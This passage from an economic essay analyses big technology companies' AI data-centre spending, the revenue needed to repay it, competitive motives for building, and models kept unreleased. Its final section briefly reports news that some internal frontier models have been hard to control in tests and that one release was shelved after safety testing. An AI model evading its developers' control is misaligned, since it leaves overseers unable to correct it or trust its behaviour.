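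Accounting probably explains much of the gap. A company that leases a data centre for fifteen years gets the capacity at once but pays for it over the term, so one analyst may count the whole lease and another only this year's payments. The companies' own figures aren't fully comparable. Microsoft's total includes finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat as purchases) and differs from the cash it pays because equipment often arrives before the bill is due, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Meta counts the principal it repays on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds of sales from its purchases when it calculates free cash flow, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

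Morgan Stanley's financing forecast also suggests that its spending total includes more than cash payments. It expects the four companies to bring in $1.23 trillion from operations in 2028 and spend $1.64 trillion, a shortfall of $410 billion, but to need only $90 billion of new debt. Share sales or savings could cover the remaining $320 billion, but some of it may be equipment that the companies lease or pay for later.

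The different counts agree much more closely on growth. Gerut cites an analyst consensus that technology companies' infrastructure spending will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Morgan Stanley's figures rise from $466 billion to $917 billion, so both show spending nearly doubling.

### Training, research and serving customers

Only a small part of this money pays for training the next model. Companies can use the same chips to train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions, so a purchase doesn't show how the chips will be used. Morgan Stanley expects Google to use its new capacity for training its Gemini models, its cloud business and AI features in Search and YouTube.

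In Amodei's example, half of a company's compute serves customers. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs. If the four companies divided their $720 billion the same way, $360 billion would go to serving customers, $324 billion to experiments and other research, and only $36 billion to final training runs. The real shares are probably quite different, since cloud companies also run ordinary software for their customers.

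Altman's argument applies to spending on research and training, which can earn a return only through better models. Revenue from current models can cover the cost of the computers that serve customers.

Growth in dollar spending also overstates growth in computing, because some of the money covers higher component costs. Microsoft's finance chief said that about three quarters of the company's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that this included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). A year earlier, the short-lived share was half. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so Microsoft now has to earn back its spending faster.

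### From spending to required revenue

Suppose the four companies spend $720 billion in one year, with three quarters going on chips that last five years and a quarter on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. Investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. The equal yearly payment that repays a cost over n years at a return of r is

payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

This gives $142 billion a year for the chips and $21 billion for the buildings. If electricity, staff, software and tax take 40 per cent of revenue, the companies need about $273 billion a year in revenue to cover both. The table shows how this changes with the life of the chips and the required return.

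| Life of chips | Required return | Yearly payment for capital | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | $164 billion | $273 billion |
| 5 years | 20% | $218 billion | $363 billion |
| 3 years | 10% | $238 billion | $397 billion |
| 3 years | 20% | $293 billion | $489 billion |

These figures assume that a chip earns the same amount every year. If computation per dollar improves 1.37-fold a year and competition lowers prices to match, an existing chip's rental price falls by 27 per cent a year. The companies would then need to bring in about $417 billion in the first year, even if chips last five years and the return is 10 per cent, because later years would bring in much less.

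The required revenue also builds up, since each year's chips must bring in their own. If the companies spent $720 billion every year from 2026 to 2030, they would need about $1.36 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 under the first row's assumptions. Goldman Sachs estimates the revenue needed by 2030 at $1.42 trillion, which is close, though the two totals may rest on different assumptions.

The consultancy Bain & Company reached a much larger figure, $6 trillion in annual revenue. According to *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026), Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 and assumes that capital spending is 25 per cent of revenue. Bain thinks existing consumer and business markets for AI could be worth up to $1.8 trillion by then, which leaves at least $4.2 trillion to come from new markets, such as robotics,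 autonomous vehicles and drug discovery.

A year earlier, Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the revenue required for 2030 at $2 trillion. It used the same ratio of revenue to spending but assumed spending of $500 billion a year. The required revenue has since tripled because expected spending tripled.

Bain's ratio replaces separate assumptions about asset life, margin and required return. Under the method above, with five-year chips and a 10 per cent return, a company that kept spending $1.5 trillion a year would eventually need $3.9 trillion in revenue. For the required revenue to reach $6 trillion, other costs would have to take about 61 per cent of revenue instead of 40 per cent. That is possible for a business that sells finished AI products and needs salespeople, programmers and support staff, but it seems too high for one that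 mainly rents out computers.

Companies can build less if the revenue doesn't appear, so the shortfall isn't a forecast of losses. But Bain's argument bears on Altman's claim because, if revenue from present markets can't cover the planned spending, the investment depends on AI crossing capability thresholds that open new markets.

Morgan Stanley is more optimistic. It calculates the return on invested capital (a year's after-tax operating profit divided by the money invested) for three kinds of business using Nvidia's GB300 systems.

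| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| Selling access to a model run on the company's own computers | $30.4 billion | 46% |
| Selling access to a model run on rented computers | $40.5 billion | 25% |

In the second business, the after-tax profit is $17.9 billion, which implies an investment of about $39 billion per gigawatt. That investment would require revenue of only about $14.7 billion per gigawatt under the first row of the earlier table. Rental revenue could therefore fall by about a third before the return dropped below 10 per cent.

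However, these returns leave little money for developing the next model. In the second business, $12.5 billion per gigawatt remains for tax and all other costs. Depreciating chips over five years and buildings over twenty would take about $6 billion of that, and tax, electricity and staff would take much of the rest. A company can earn 46 per cent a year from serving an existing model while losing money on the research behind its successor.

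The returns also depend on finding enough customers. Morgan Stanley expects the four companies' total capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2025 to 144 in 2028. Renting out the extra 108 gigawatts at $23 billion per gigawatt would bring in about $2.5 trillion a year. The bank expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027. Unless business spending tripled, most of the difference would have to come from consumers, advertisers and the companies' own products.

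Recent cloud sales give some support to the optimists. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sold $110 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $71 billion a year earlier, an increase of $157 billion at an annual rate. On the mildest assumptions in the table, the $404 billion that technology companies spent in 2025 would need to bring in about $153 billion a year. But part of the cloud growth would have happened without AI. AI developers also pay some of their cloud bills with investors' money, which can run out before the data centres have paid for themselves.

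### Whether the spending is still exponential

In 2026 the spending is still growing exponentially, but Morgan Stanley expects growth to slow sharply over the next two years.

The table applies the earlier rule for the best training budget. It assumes that training keeps a constant share of capital spending, the market stays the same size, and each dollar buys 4.11 times as much effective compute as it did the year before. The fourth column gives the elasticity of value to compute (k) at which the year's growth in spending would be right.

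| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Growth | k that fits this growth | Years for effective compute to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 466 | | | |
| 2026 | 917 | 97% | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| 2027 | 1,470 | 60% | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 1,640 | 12% | 0.07 | 1.5 |

Even doubling spending could be justified without increasing returns. In a fixed market, a k of 0.32 would be enough, and a growing market would lower the required k. But the rule gives only the rate at which the best budget grows. If the companies already overspent in 2025, increasing spending at that rate would keep them above the best budget.

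The last column shows why progress could continue even if spending grew more slowly. If spending growth fell to 12 per cent, effective compute would still rise tenfold every eighteen months, because most of the increase would come from better chips and algorithms. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, since new algorithms seem to help less without larger training runs.

A slowdown would be harder on the AI developers. OpenAI has been tripling its spending on compute each year, and Anthropic's has grown faster. For a while, they can grow faster than the companies that own the data centres by renting a larger share of the total capacity. Eventually they would have to slow to the pace of new construction, build more data centres of their own or find other suppliers.

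### Limits on construction and money

Morgan Stanley attributes the expected slowdown to shortages of chips, server racks, land, electricity and labour, and to the companies having already started building for demand in 2027 to 2029. So growth of 12 per cent in 2028 wouldn't show that customers had lost interest or that bigger models no longer earned a return.

Microsoft has already run into such delays. Its third-quarter spending fell below analysts' forecasts partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Bengio and colleagues list energy among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

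These limits also make Amodei's extrapolation look too fast. At the pace he described to Patel, the industry would add 90 to 135 gigawatts in 2028. Morgan Stanley expects Google, one of the biggest builders, to add about 11 gigawatts that year.

Money is becoming a constraint too. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet had its first negative free cash flow in at least a decade, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). In the third quarter, its capital spending was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow, by Rijo's calculation. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back no stock.

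Alphabet is in no danger of running out of money soon. It made a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter, and a temporary rise in inventories and other working capital explains part of the cash shortfall. But *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, so the company can't easily stop spending if the next model disappoints.

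Morgan Stanley expects the four companies' need for new debt to fall from $238 billion in 2026 to $90 billion in 2028. This depends on cash from operations rising by two thirds over those two years. If that cash grew only half as much, the companies would have about $245 billion less in 2028 than Morgan Stanley expects and would have to borrow more or build less.

### Reasons to invest without accelerating returns

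Companies may have good reasons to build even if each step in capability is worth less than the last. These reasons can also lead them to build too much.

Rivalry is an obvious reason for the spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company has to invest to keep its lead in cloud computing, according to 鲍's account of the call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. He also expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most businesses using several. If he is right, no developer will keep the lead it spent money to gain.

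Suppose two developers each earn $50 billion a year, and either can spend $20 billion to take $30 billion of profit from the other. If only one spends, it gains $10 billion and its rival loses $30 billion. If both spend, the market stays evenly split and each is $20 billion poorer. Each developer therefore does better by spending, whether or not its rival does.

Companies also invest to protect their existing sales. Google's search business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, 12 per cent more than a year before, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was helping search queries grow at their fastest rate in five years. At that level of sales, preventing a 10 per cent loss would preserve about $25 billion in revenue a year. On the mildest assumptions in the revenue table, that could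 justify about $67 billion of capital spending, even with no new customers.

Defensive spending is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what Google would have lost without AI. It can also lead two companies to justify separate data centres with the same revenue. Google may build one to keep the $25 billion while a rival builds another to win it, but only one of them will collect the money. Bain & Company's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) estimates how much profit AI could put in play across all industries by 2035. Profit that moves from one company to another can be worth competing for, but the move doesn't increase total profit.

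A third reason is that the owner of a data centre can rent it out if its own models fail. Customers have signed up for a great deal of future capacity. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* puts its contracted commercial backlog at $677 billion, which also includes products other than AI. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion (nearly $7 billion a year) on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity.

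Renting out spare capacity is a good fallback for one company with a poor model. It works much less well if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because all the owners will be looking for tenants at the same time and rental prices will fall. Each owner may think this fallback makes its investment safe, even though they can't all use it at once. Contracts help only if the tenants can pay, so Anthropic's promise protects Microsoft from an ordinary slow year at Anthropic, but not from Anthropic's bankruptcy.

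### Models that companies build but don't sell

A more capable model earns nothing from customers if its developer decides it is unsafe to release. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

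Such a model is worth only what it adds inside the company. It can write code, suggest experiments or help train a model that the company does sell. So the money spent on it may not be wasted, but the return is slower and less certain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and work on the shelved model may well have contributed to it.

Suppose internal use provides a fifth of a model's value and sales provide the rest. Under the rule for the best budget, if the developer knew in advance that it couldn't sell the model, its best training budget would fall by 96 per cent at a k of 0.5, and by 90 per cent at a k of 0.3. If it expected a 70 per cent chance of release, the budget would fall by 42 per cent at a k of 0.5. Internal use would have to be worth far more than that fifth to support the same spending without sales.

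A model that the developer can't release could be worth more if AI speeds up AI research enough. But customers would benefit from the faster research through a later model, which the developer may also be unable to release. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger, as Anthropic told Axios.

Release may also become less likely as capability rises. Suppose a step in capability doubles what customers would pay but cuts the chance of release from 90 to 40 per cent. Expected sales then fall by 11 per cent, from 0.9 to 0.8 times what the old model would earn if released. Research that then raised the chance of release from 40 to 80 per cent would double expected sales, just as another doubling in what customers would pay would, and might not require a larger training run.
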